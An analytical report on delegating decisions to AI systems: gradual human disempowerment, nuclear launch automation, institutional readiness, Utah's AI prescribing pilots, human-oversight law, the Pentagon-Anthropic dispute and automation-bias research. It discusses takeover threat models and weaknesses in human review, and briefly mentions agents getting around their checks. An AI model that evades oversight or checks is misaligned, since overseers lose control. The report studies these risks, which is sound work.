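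1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also do so without trying, because the systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. If AI systems supply the labour and thought instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
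4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The damage spreads between systems. For example, companies can use economic power to obtain favourable laws, which bring them more economic power.
6. People may end up unable to influence outcomes or command resources, possibly including what they need to survive.

People and institutions can bring this about by following their own incentives, even if no AI system seeks power. Kulveit and colleagues support the second step with the example of rentier states, which rely on oil revenue and other external income. Because these states depend less on their citizens' taxes, they can more easily ignore them. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might do the same.

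The argument implies that restraint by one country will fail. If some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to preserve human influence, the most powerful economies may be those where people have the least influence. Kulveit and colleagues therefore see limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps that depend on international coordination.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains the fullest set of objections. People who no longer earn wages would still own capital, and if AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to the human owners. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. Most people might lose their influence, but the owners and leaders would keep theirs, leaving power extremely concentrated among humans. In the notes' estimate, the disempowerment of everyone, assuming AI is aligned, is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration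 or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Supporters of the original argument can reply that ownership doesn't guarantee control. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also point out that aligning individual AI systems isn't enough, because each can faithfully follow its instructions while the larger system drifts away from human interests. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's post about the paper, argues that few people now regret the aristocracy's decline, so a peaceful loss of human power might also be good from an impartial point of view. His argument is about whether the outcome would be bad and doesn't address the pressure to delegate.

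*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also gives reasons to doubt that competition would leave leaders without a choice. A few states and companies dominate AI, and a few dozen people run them. These leaders are probably in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation can be stable, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming. But the notes also describe a harder case, with about 20 leading AI companies, several geopolitical blocs and hundreds of firms adapting the models for customers. Each would struggle to notice when another had delegated more than agreed. Whether leaders have a choice therefore depends mainly on how many competitors remain. If there are few, their leaders can still refuse to delegate, but a supplier or a small country that depends on them may have to delegate anyway.

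In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises such scenarios for leaving out resistance. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, as though people would lose their influence without organising, striking or voting against it. Nuclear power met such resistance when accidents that harmed people locally provoked a backlash that severely limited the technology in many countries. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

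People have to notice what they are losing before they can resist. They may fail to notice even in a slow process, which should give them more time than a sudden takeover would, and perhaps capable AI systems to help them respond. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that when an AI system decides by an explicit objective, its decisions look more legitimate than an official's personal judgement. They look most legitimate in fields too complex for anyone to check, so people may trust the system most where they oversee it least.

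*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic way of regaining their influence, so widespread dependence or temporary delegation would not be enough. The argument is therefore strongest where delegation destroys the skills and institutions that people would need to reverse it. As a forecast for all of society, it depends on a long series of uncertain steps, but its account of competitive pressure already fits particular industries.

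### Why nuclear launch stayed with people

Lack of time alone does not make delegation necessary. States have not automated nuclear launch, even though a president may have only a few minutes to respond once officers have checked a warning. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine can take less than half as long. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs about having six minutes to decide whether to unleash Armageddon over a blip on a radar screen.

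On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. Ground radar later confirmed that nothing was coming. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have caught the error. But a system that launched automatically on a satellite warning would have started a nuclear war.

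The Soviet Union came closest to delegation with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985. According to people who worked on it, leaders could activate it in a crisis. It then looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether it could still reach the military command. If it detected explosions and could not reach the command, it passed launch authority to a few officers in a deep bunker, who could send up rockets that would radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without the officers but rejected it.

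Perimeter also reduced the pressure to decide quickly. A leader who received a doubtful warning could activate it and wait, because the country could retaliate even if he was killed. Missile submarines serve the same purpose for several nuclear states. A state that can retaliate after an attack doesn't have to launch before the first missile lands, so it can keep a person in charge.

A state would also gain very little by automating the launch decision, because its rival could still retaliate, whereas a single false alarm could destroy both. Each side therefore prefers that neither automates, as in the stag hunt, and few enough states are involved that each can study the others closely. Leaders also have a personal reason to refuse, since few want to give up their most important power.

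In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control such decisions. Russia joined neither statement, and compliance is hard to verify. Even if governments keep these commitments, human control could be weak. If an AI system filters the sensor readings that reach the president, a human still gives the order but may have little basis for refusing to give it.

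Nuclear launch decisions show that institutions can resist extreme time pressure when they have another way to protect themselves. Building that alternative took decades and enormous sums of money. A warship's crew has no such alternative, because it can't absorb the first missile and decide afterwards. For any other urgent decision, an institution should ask whether it could survive a delay and what it would cost to make that possible.

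### Do organisations set the pace?

The main opposing view is that AI will spread too slowly to force most institutions to delegate soon. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", meaning that, like electricity or the internet, it is transformative but subject to human control and slow to change how people work. They treat inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products as separate stages, and expect the full economic effects to take decades. However fast methods improved, organisations would still have to change their workflows, train their staff and learn what can go wrong.

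Their main historical example is electricity, which had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they hired, trained and managed workers before they gained much from electric motors.

Institutions are slow to delegate safety-critical work to AI partly because the systems are hard to test. Epic, a hospital software supplier, built a sepsis prediction tool that performed well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis, so the tool was relying partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. A hospital that declines to use such a tool loses little. Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled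 AI to make too many errors to be good business, and human work to consist increasingly of controlling AI systems. They exclude military AI from this analysis.

They also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour and make decisions about them, including criminal risk and child maltreatment. Most of these still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. This supports their claim that advanced methods spread slowly where errors have serious consequences. But it also shows that institutions were willing to base decisions about people on very simple systems, so slow adoption of the best AI doesn't prove that delegation is slow.

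Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position for a period of faster progress. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but still think that human and organisational change will set the pace. They reject both the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the view that existing institutions should stay as they are. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. Kapoor and colleagues treat this as a reason to ask how to speed up trials. Their position is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, because removing a bottleneck also removes a source of delay.

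*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that gradual effects don't show that AI is a normal technology, because the effects may be gradual only at first. It is also somewhat unclear what the label "normal" rules out. *Is "AI as Normal Technology" a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan describes a foreseeable future where chief executives could defer most of their big decisions to AI systems. If that counts as normal, the theory implies a limit on how fast institutions delegate, but not on how much they eventually delegate.

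Surveys support the claim that many people use AI, but for only a small share of their work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor note that this use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, the economists who ran that survey, later put the share of work hours at 4.1% for November 2024 and 5.7% for August 2025. At that rate, the share doubles about every 19 months, whereas METR's time horizons double every three to six and a half months. The two quantities measure different things, and the latest survey figure is more than a year old, but people's use of AI at work was growing far more slowly than the systems' ability to do that work.

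Hours of use are also a poor measure of delegation. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve a letter has used AI without giving it authority over anything. In early 2026, agents that act for their users were widely used in software development but, according to The Decoder, barely existed elsewhere. Programmers can test the result, undo mistakes and change their tools without asking a regulator. AI companies, which compete on speed, have delegated the most.

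The evidence supports the second premise only for some kinds of decision. Delegation is already necessary where a person can't react in time or where institutions can't afford enough staff to handle the volume. It may soon become necessary for firms whose rivals gain by delegating and don't pay for any harm this causes. Hospitals, courts and regulators can mostly still refuse. Organisations move slowly, which gives them more time to prepare but also delays training reviewers and setting up appeals. A budget cut or the retirement of experienced staff could force a hospital to rely on an AI system before it has learned to supervise one.

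## What an institution needs before it can delegate safely

The third premise is that safe delegation requires institutional abilities that are now mostly missing. It is easier to establish whether an institution needs these abilities than whether it has them, because few researchers have tried to measure readiness.

### The parts of readiness

Before a benefits office lets an AI system calculate claimants' incomes, it needs a written mandate for the system. The OECD working group describes an agentic system as one for which a person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step, so the system has to fill in whatever the person leaves out. If the office tells the system to use tax records but forgets to mention claimants whose income has just changed, the system may look at a woman's good salary from last year and refuse her emergency help, even though she lost her job last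 week. Without a written rule for such cases, nobody can say whether the refusal was a mistake.

The office also needs a way to check results that does not depend on complaints, because people who receive too much money rarely complain. Staff therefore have to recalculate a random sample of claims, preferably before they see the system's answer, since reviewers tend to agree with a machine.

Sampling misses most individual errors, so claimants need a right of appeal. If an employer has reported a man's wages twice, he can spot the mistake at once, but a 5% sample has a 95% chance of missing his case. Without an appeal, he loses money and the office keeps repeating the error, as Australian officials did for years under the Robodebt welfare scheme.

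Someone must then be responsible for correcting the error and have the authority to change the result. Otherwise the supplier can blame the tax records, the tax authority can blame the employer, and the caseworker can truthfully say she didn't do the calculation.

Finally, the office needs the power to withdraw the system and the capacity to work without it. A manager who finds a fault can do little if the contract runs for three more years and only the supplier can switch the system off. Even a manager who is allowed to switch it off will hesitate if the staff who used to do the calculations have left, because claimants would wait months to be paid.

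How much of each ability an institution needs depends on the decision. A spam filter, for example, needs almost no appeals process. The premise is most convincing for decisions where mistakes do serious harm and the people affected cannot easily undo them.

### Attempts to measure readiness

In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) examine the institution that will use an AI system, whereas most evaluations examine the system itself. They developed their framework, Institutional Alignment Readiness, from two projects in a large, unnamed national school system. In one, a computer vision system estimated young pupils' body measurements from photographs so that schools could refer children who might need help. The developers had an early model within two months, but spent more than six further months extending data collection to other schools because they had to negotiate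 approval and access at each site. The system has reached only about a dozen schools.

The other project analysed recordings of children reading aloud for signs of learning difficulties. Before a wider rollout, internal reviewers demanded limits on who could see the risk scores, precautions against stigmatising labels and a formal route for referring children, among other conditions.

Legara and colleagues derived five requirements from these cases. The system has to fit the institution's approval process and daily work, and the institution needs suitable data, qualified people to oversee the results, funding that continues after the pilot and a clear legal basis. Depending on what is missing, an institution may be ready for internal validation, a limited pilot, broader deployment or none of these. Doubts about whether schools may legally share data could stop a project, while a shortage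 of trained operators might only limit it to a pilot.

The framework deliberately has no score, and two cases would be too few to support one. Legara and colleagues drew the requirements from the same projects they use to illustrate them, so the good fit is unsurprising. A stronger test would rate institutions before deployment and then see which projects ran into trouble. Both systems only flag children for a person to assess, so the framework's indicators cover how to keep a system funded and maintained but not how to manage without it. Being able to manage without a system matters more once it makes decisions.

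Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, worries more about readiness going out of date. Xavier cites OECD scenarios for AI up to 2030 that range from a plateau to accelerating progress, none of which the OECD thinks current evidence can rule out. Public bodies therefore need arrangements that would work in any of them. Xavier's framework has six layers:

1. Monitor what AI systems can do.
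2. Sort uses by type of risk, by sector and by how easily people can reverse an error.
3. Decide in advance which events will trigger tighter controls.
4. Combine several safeguards, since any one may fail.
5. Redesign the work around the system, including training and the right to override it.
6. Review the arrangements on a fixed cycle, such as every quarter.

The triggers in the third layer are the most useful for delegation. For example, a benefits office could commit to having staff resume approving every calculation if claimants win more than 5% of their appeals in a month. This commitment is easier to make before the office depends on the system. However, Xavier proposes no thresholds and acknowledges not having tested the framework.

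The most systematic measurement comes from universities. Poudyal (2026), in *Stress-testing university AI governance*, collected 133 public documents from five universities in Western Australia and checked whether the documents would settle 15 hypothetical cases. The cases covered five activities, each at three degrees of AI autonomy. In one set of three, an AI system helps a student draft an assignment, produces the assignment for her, or completes a semester's assessments alone.

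For each case, Poudyal scored the documents from 0 to 3 on six points, including whether they gave someone the authority and criteria to decide, and whether an affected person could tell what to do next. A high score on one point could not make up for a failure on another, because a clear principle does not help a student if nobody has the authority to decide her case. The table counts the outcomes for all five universities. "Structured discretion" means that a named authority applies stated criteria, with a route for review.

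| Role of the AI system | Settled by a rule | Structured discretion | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assists a person | 2 | 14 | 9 |
| Does a bounded task under human review | 4 | 0 | 21 |
| Acts with little human review | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 55 |

The documents left 73% of the cases indeterminate. The universities did best where AI resembled something they already governed. Four of the five universities had a clear answer for an AI system that produces an assignment, but none had a complete procedure for one that attends class in a student's place.

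In 50 of the 55 indeterminate cases, the documents named a responsible role but gave it too few criteria or too little procedure. In 30 of those 50, that was the only serious gap. If naming a role were enough, the share of all cases with a serious gap would fall from 67% to 27%, so the result depends heavily on how much detail is required. The strict standard seems right for delegation, since sending a student to the faculty does little good if the faculty has no basis for deciding.

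Poudyal coded every case alone. The study used only public documents, so internal procedures might settle some of the cases, and staff can also improvise. The bottom row of results is less worrying than it looks, because a university with no plans to let AI systems act alone has little reason to write rules for them yet. The row for bounded tasks is more troubling, because students can already delegate such work and the universities had a clear answer in only four of 25 cases.

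There is less evidence about governments. The OECD found that nearly all its member governments have adopted AI, but this includes any use of AI, so it does not show how many have given agents authority to act. Officials in the OECD working group, who come from countries with different laws and technical capacities, share the view that governance is falling behind, but this is their own judgement, not an official OECD finding.

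Readiness is also hard to judge inside the AI companies, which delegate the most. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, planned in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) to devote much of the year to automated AI research and to "AI Handoff". In autumn 2026 it proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, with deep and lasting access, and publish their assessments of the companies' claims. The American think tank IFP recommends that companies publish information about trends and risks in the automation of their research, and that Congress legislate for transparency about how they manage those risks.

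The share of research a company has automated would be a poor measure of readiness by itself. A company whose agents write 90% of its code may be well prepared if staff regularly reject the agents' plans, but badly prepared if staff have stopped reading them. Companies would also have to report how many of the agents' decisions people review and overturn, and how often agents get around the checks. Anthropic's proposed measurements, which include how well people can oversee its agents, cover some of this.

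### A rule for widening and narrowing authority

Even a well-prepared institution has to decide how much authority to give a system and when to change it. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes a formal rule. The organisation keeps an independent reference process, such as an established model, and blends its recommendation with the AI system's:

*action* = α × *AI recommendation* + (1 − α) × *reference recommendation*

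The weight α runs from 0, where the organisation ignores the AI system, to 1, where it follows the system completely. Suppose the AI system recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares and the reference process recommends 40%. With α at 0.25, the organisation puts in 50%.

At each step the organisation chooses the α that promises the best results over time, after subtracting several penalties. These cover operational risk, departures from the reference process, the cost of intervening, and a quantity that Dixon calls Belief-at-Risk (BaR):

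BaR = *H* × (1 + *D*) × *C*

*H* measures how uncertain the organisation is about its situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. *D* measures how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and *C* is the loss it expects. The rule multiplies BaR by α, so the penalty for uncertainty is proportional to the AI system's authority.

Suppose an investment firm has consistently estimated a 10% chance of a market crisis, which would cost it one unit. *H* is then 0.47, *C* is 0.1 and BaR is about 0.05. The AI system then supplies evidence that puts the chance at 90%. Using Bayes' rule, the firm weighs 0.1 × 0.9 for a crisis against 0.9 × 0.1 for no crisis. These are equal, so it raises its estimate to 50%. *H* rises to 1, *C* to 0.5 and *D* to 0.51, which makes BaR about 0.76, or 16 times as high as before. Other things being equal, the firm gives the AI system less authority until the risk is clearer.

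Oddly, if the firm becomes certain that a crisis has begun, *H* falls to zero and so does BaR, however large the expected loss. Only the other penalties would then restrain the AI system. Dixon allows the BaR formula to be replaced with another measure of risk, though.

Dixon tested the rule in simulated financial markets, with 500 runs for each of four kinds of AI system. The table gives average annual growth.

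| Simulated AI system | Reference process only | AI system only | Dixon's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Fragile, then fails | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Perfect | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

When the AI system was fragile, the rule turned a loss into a gain and cut the portfolio's largest fall from 35% to 12.5%, but it reduced growth by nearly three percentage points a year when the system was perfect. A firm that ignored the system would have done about as well as one that followed the rule when the system was fragile, and better when it was bad, so the rule is worth its complexity only if the system might turn out to be good.

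Dixon also compared the rule with five simpler ones, and it came first in three of four settings. The comparison favoured the rule, because the score was based on much the same things that the rule is designed to maximise. On investment return relative to risk, it only tied with a rule that delegates when the AI system reports enough confidence.

In another test, Dixon changed only the confidence that the AI system reported, and the system's authority did not change. This is a sensible property, but it follows from the set-up, in which the reported confidence affects nothing else. An overconfident system could still mislead the organisation through the probabilities it supplies as evidence.

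The rule suits markets because prices reveal many errors quickly and an investor can follow a recommendation partway. A benefits office cannot partly approve a claim, but it could let the system decide a growing share of claims. It might then wait months for appeals to reveal the errors. The rule also assumes that the reference process remains available, but in a real office that process would get worse as staff lost practice. The office would have to keep paying for fallback capacity even while α was high.

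### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah widens an AI system's authority in fixed stages. In October 2026 the New York company Nolla Health launched a pilot there in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. Patients answer questions about their medical history and scan their faces with an app. The system can prescribe only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne and refers severe or complex cases to a doctor, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026).

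The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) puts several readiness requirements in writing. The state waives certain rules for 12 months, and only for the services in Nolla's approved proposal. Nolla must monitor the system and may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical, medical or legal harm. The state does not have to pay for fallback capacity, because doctors still treat acne.

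The office cannot grant such an agreement without working with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Utah's legislature created the office in 2024, and the office's first prescribing pilot began in January 2026. So a state can build much of what it needs for a narrow task in under two years, which counts against a sweeping version of the third premise.

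ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
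3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involves a side effect or an escalation to a doctor. (Becker's Hospital Review reported a weekly sample.)

To reach the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

Suppose the physicians find no serious errors in the first 500 cases. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)^500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.6%. A clean record would therefore rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence.

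The true bound is probably looser. Physicians approve the first 100 prescriptions in advance, so only the other 400 can show whether the system harms patients when it acts alone. A clean record in 400 cases bounds the rate at about 0.75%. If reviewers notice only half of the serious errors, the bound for 500 cases doubles to 1.2%. These bounds also hold only if later patients resemble the first 500 and nobody changes the model. The agreement target is imprecise because the true rate could be as low as 89% even if physicians and the system agree in 95 of the first 100 cases.

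Sampling in the final stage would do little to catch rare errors. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and six contained a serious error, a 10% sample would miss all six about 53% of the time. The pilot therefore relies on patients to report problems by messaging a physician through the app, at no extra cost.

For acne, this is probably enough. A patient can usually see that a cream is irritating her skin and stop using it, and doctors have decades of evidence about these treatments. The narrow mandate provides most of the safety, and the 500 reviewed cases mainly guard against a badly faulty system.

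Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI system renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. If they found no serious errors in those 1,250 cases, the 95% upper limit on the serious error rate would be about 0.24%.

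According to a summary of the first results on the website Human Progress, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97% of those recommendations. This test is lenient because, if the two physicians judged independently, each would need to agree only about 83% of the time to reach 97%. The system passed the remaining cases to a physician, which reviewers judged appropriate in 69% of reviews and too cautious in the rest.

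In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) rejected the call because physicians were still approving every renewal. It added that officials received monthly reports and could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. The board is only advisory, and the power to withdraw the system belongs to the office that runs the programme, whose aims include fostering innovation as well as protecting the public. An independent body with the power to suspend pilots would be a stronger safeguard.

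Utah also moved into a more sensitive field before the earlier pilot had finished its first phase. In mid-March it signed an agreement allowing an AI system from Legion Health to renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). The system cannot diagnose patients or start treatment, and its authority also widens in stages.

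For more serious decisions, 500 cases would be far too few. At an error rate of 0.6%, a child protection agency that made 10,000 decisions a year would make 60 serious errors. To be confident that the rate was no higher than one in 10,000, it would need to check about 30,000 cases and find no serious errors, or about 47,000 if it found one. That would take three to five years, and the supplier would probably replace the model several times in that period. Reviewers would also struggle to recognise many of the errors, because these decisions depend on judgement. The agency could protect children during testing by running the system alongside its staff without giving it any authority, but the testing would take just as long.

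## Whether human approval keeps a decision in human hands

Utah's pilots start with physicians approving each prescription, and most laws on automated decisions rely on the same safeguard. A person who approves an AI system's decisions has formal authority over them, but whether they have actual authority depends on how often they would notice and reject a wrong one.

### What the law asks of the human

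Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

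Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If an official signs every refusal, the organisation can argue that Article 22 no longer applies, even if the official has never disagreed with the system. European data protection authorities have advised that the human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, but Article 22 itself does not contain this test.

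In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency, which argued that it only calculated scores and left the decisions to banks. If the Court had accepted this argument, the bank could have blamed the score, the agency could have said it had decided nothing, and the applicant would have had nobody to challenge. The ruling comes close to a legal test of who actually has authority over a decision, but the Court did not say how often a lender must depart from the score before it stops drawing strongly on it.

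Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or to assess benefit claims, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Another article requires the organisations that use these systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act does not require a person to approve each decision, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it (with some exemptions for police and border control). The Act sets no maximum caseload, minimum time per case or share of errors that an overseer must catch.

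American policy on autonomous weapons is looser still. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, but it does not define "appropriate levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for keeping this ambiguity from the 2012 version.

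Under the directive, a commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and for how long a weapon may operate, without approving each target. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and three again before fielding. A weapon that finds and prioritises targets but leaves the selection to an operator counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from this review, although its ranking may largely determine which targets the operator selects. Semi-autonomous weapons roughly match what academics call "human in the loop", according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

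### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American military's use of Claude led to a dispute over who may require human control when the law does not. The facts appear in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic's terms for military customers had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, demanded access to Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

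Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also thought AI made surveillance possible on a scale that existing law did not anticipate. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over his department. In February and March 2026, he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excluded it from sensitive military contracts, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

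The restrictions gave Anthropic less power than a veto would. They existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off. The Pentagon's best evidence of a veto was an official's account of a December 2025 meeting, at which Anthropic's leaders allegedly said that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. If a commander had to wait for the company's permission, the company would have a part in the decision. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond its usage policy.

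On 27 August 2026 the court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and misused the statute. It added that the department remained free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different statute. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that openly enforces limits on its product is not the kind of risk for which the statute allows blacklisting.

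Both rulings stood in late 2026. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The government's supporters have a serious argument about accountability. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier who can withhold technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. But if those officials let a weapon choose its own targets, their accountability depends on how well they can predict its behaviour. At the May hearing, a judge who later joined the majority called the technology "a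 fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This opacity is a reason for caution with any supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than others.

Neither case settled whether a person must approve an attack. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. Two months after Hegseth proposed the command, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

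### How often reviewers catch errors

Automation bias can lead a reviewer to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to miss a problem that the system did not flag (an error of omission). *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured errors of commission in a sample from West Point, the American military academy, and another from the general public. The rate was below 10% in both. The study's design could not detect errors of omission, which may matter more to an officer monitoring a screen when the system fails to show a threat.

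Medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assessments with AI, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to the AI's side. The change corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38, about 7% of all assessments with AI.

The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. When experts changed sides, they did so for the worse 57% of the time. That proportion depends on how often the AI erred in the experiment, so it would be lower with a more accurate system. Under time pressure, the frequency of reversals from right to wrong stayed at about 7%, but the experts' errors were larger. The comparison is only descriptive because the data were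 too sparse for the planned statistical tests.

A system's good record can also make people less careful. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, 181 professional recruiters received AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each application, picked its recommended candidate more automatically and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI.

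Human review can make a good system worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both, as in one bird identification task where people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When the AI was better, adding people tended to lower the score. In a task to identify fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the two together 69%.

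The arithmetic explains why good systems are hard to improve by review. Let *a* be the AI system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review increases accuracy only if

(1 − *a*)·*c* > *a·f*, or *c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*)

If the system is right 80% of the time, the reviewer must be more than four times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one for review to reduce errors. The ratio must exceed 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy. A reviewer who catches half the errors of a 99% accurate system adds more errors than she removes if she wrongly overturns more than about one correct answer in 200.

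These experiments may exaggerate the problem for professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who are paid to finish quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on work like their own, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions had much weaker evidence of it. Thirteen studies are too few to separate the effects of expertise and motivation, but they suggest that the reviewer's incentives matter.

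### Why a rational worker may stop checking

Review can fail even without bias, because checking takes effort and the worker receives only part of the benefit. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses between doing a task by hand, delegating it to AI unchecked, and delegating it with some checking. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. Each worker picks the option with the greatest personal benefit after subtracting the effort involved.

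With the paper's default values, a better AI system can lead to worse results. The worker gains 8 units from a correct result and loses 6 from a wrong one. By hand, the worker gets 75% of tasks right. If each task takes 2 units of effort, the expected return is 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2 = 2.5.

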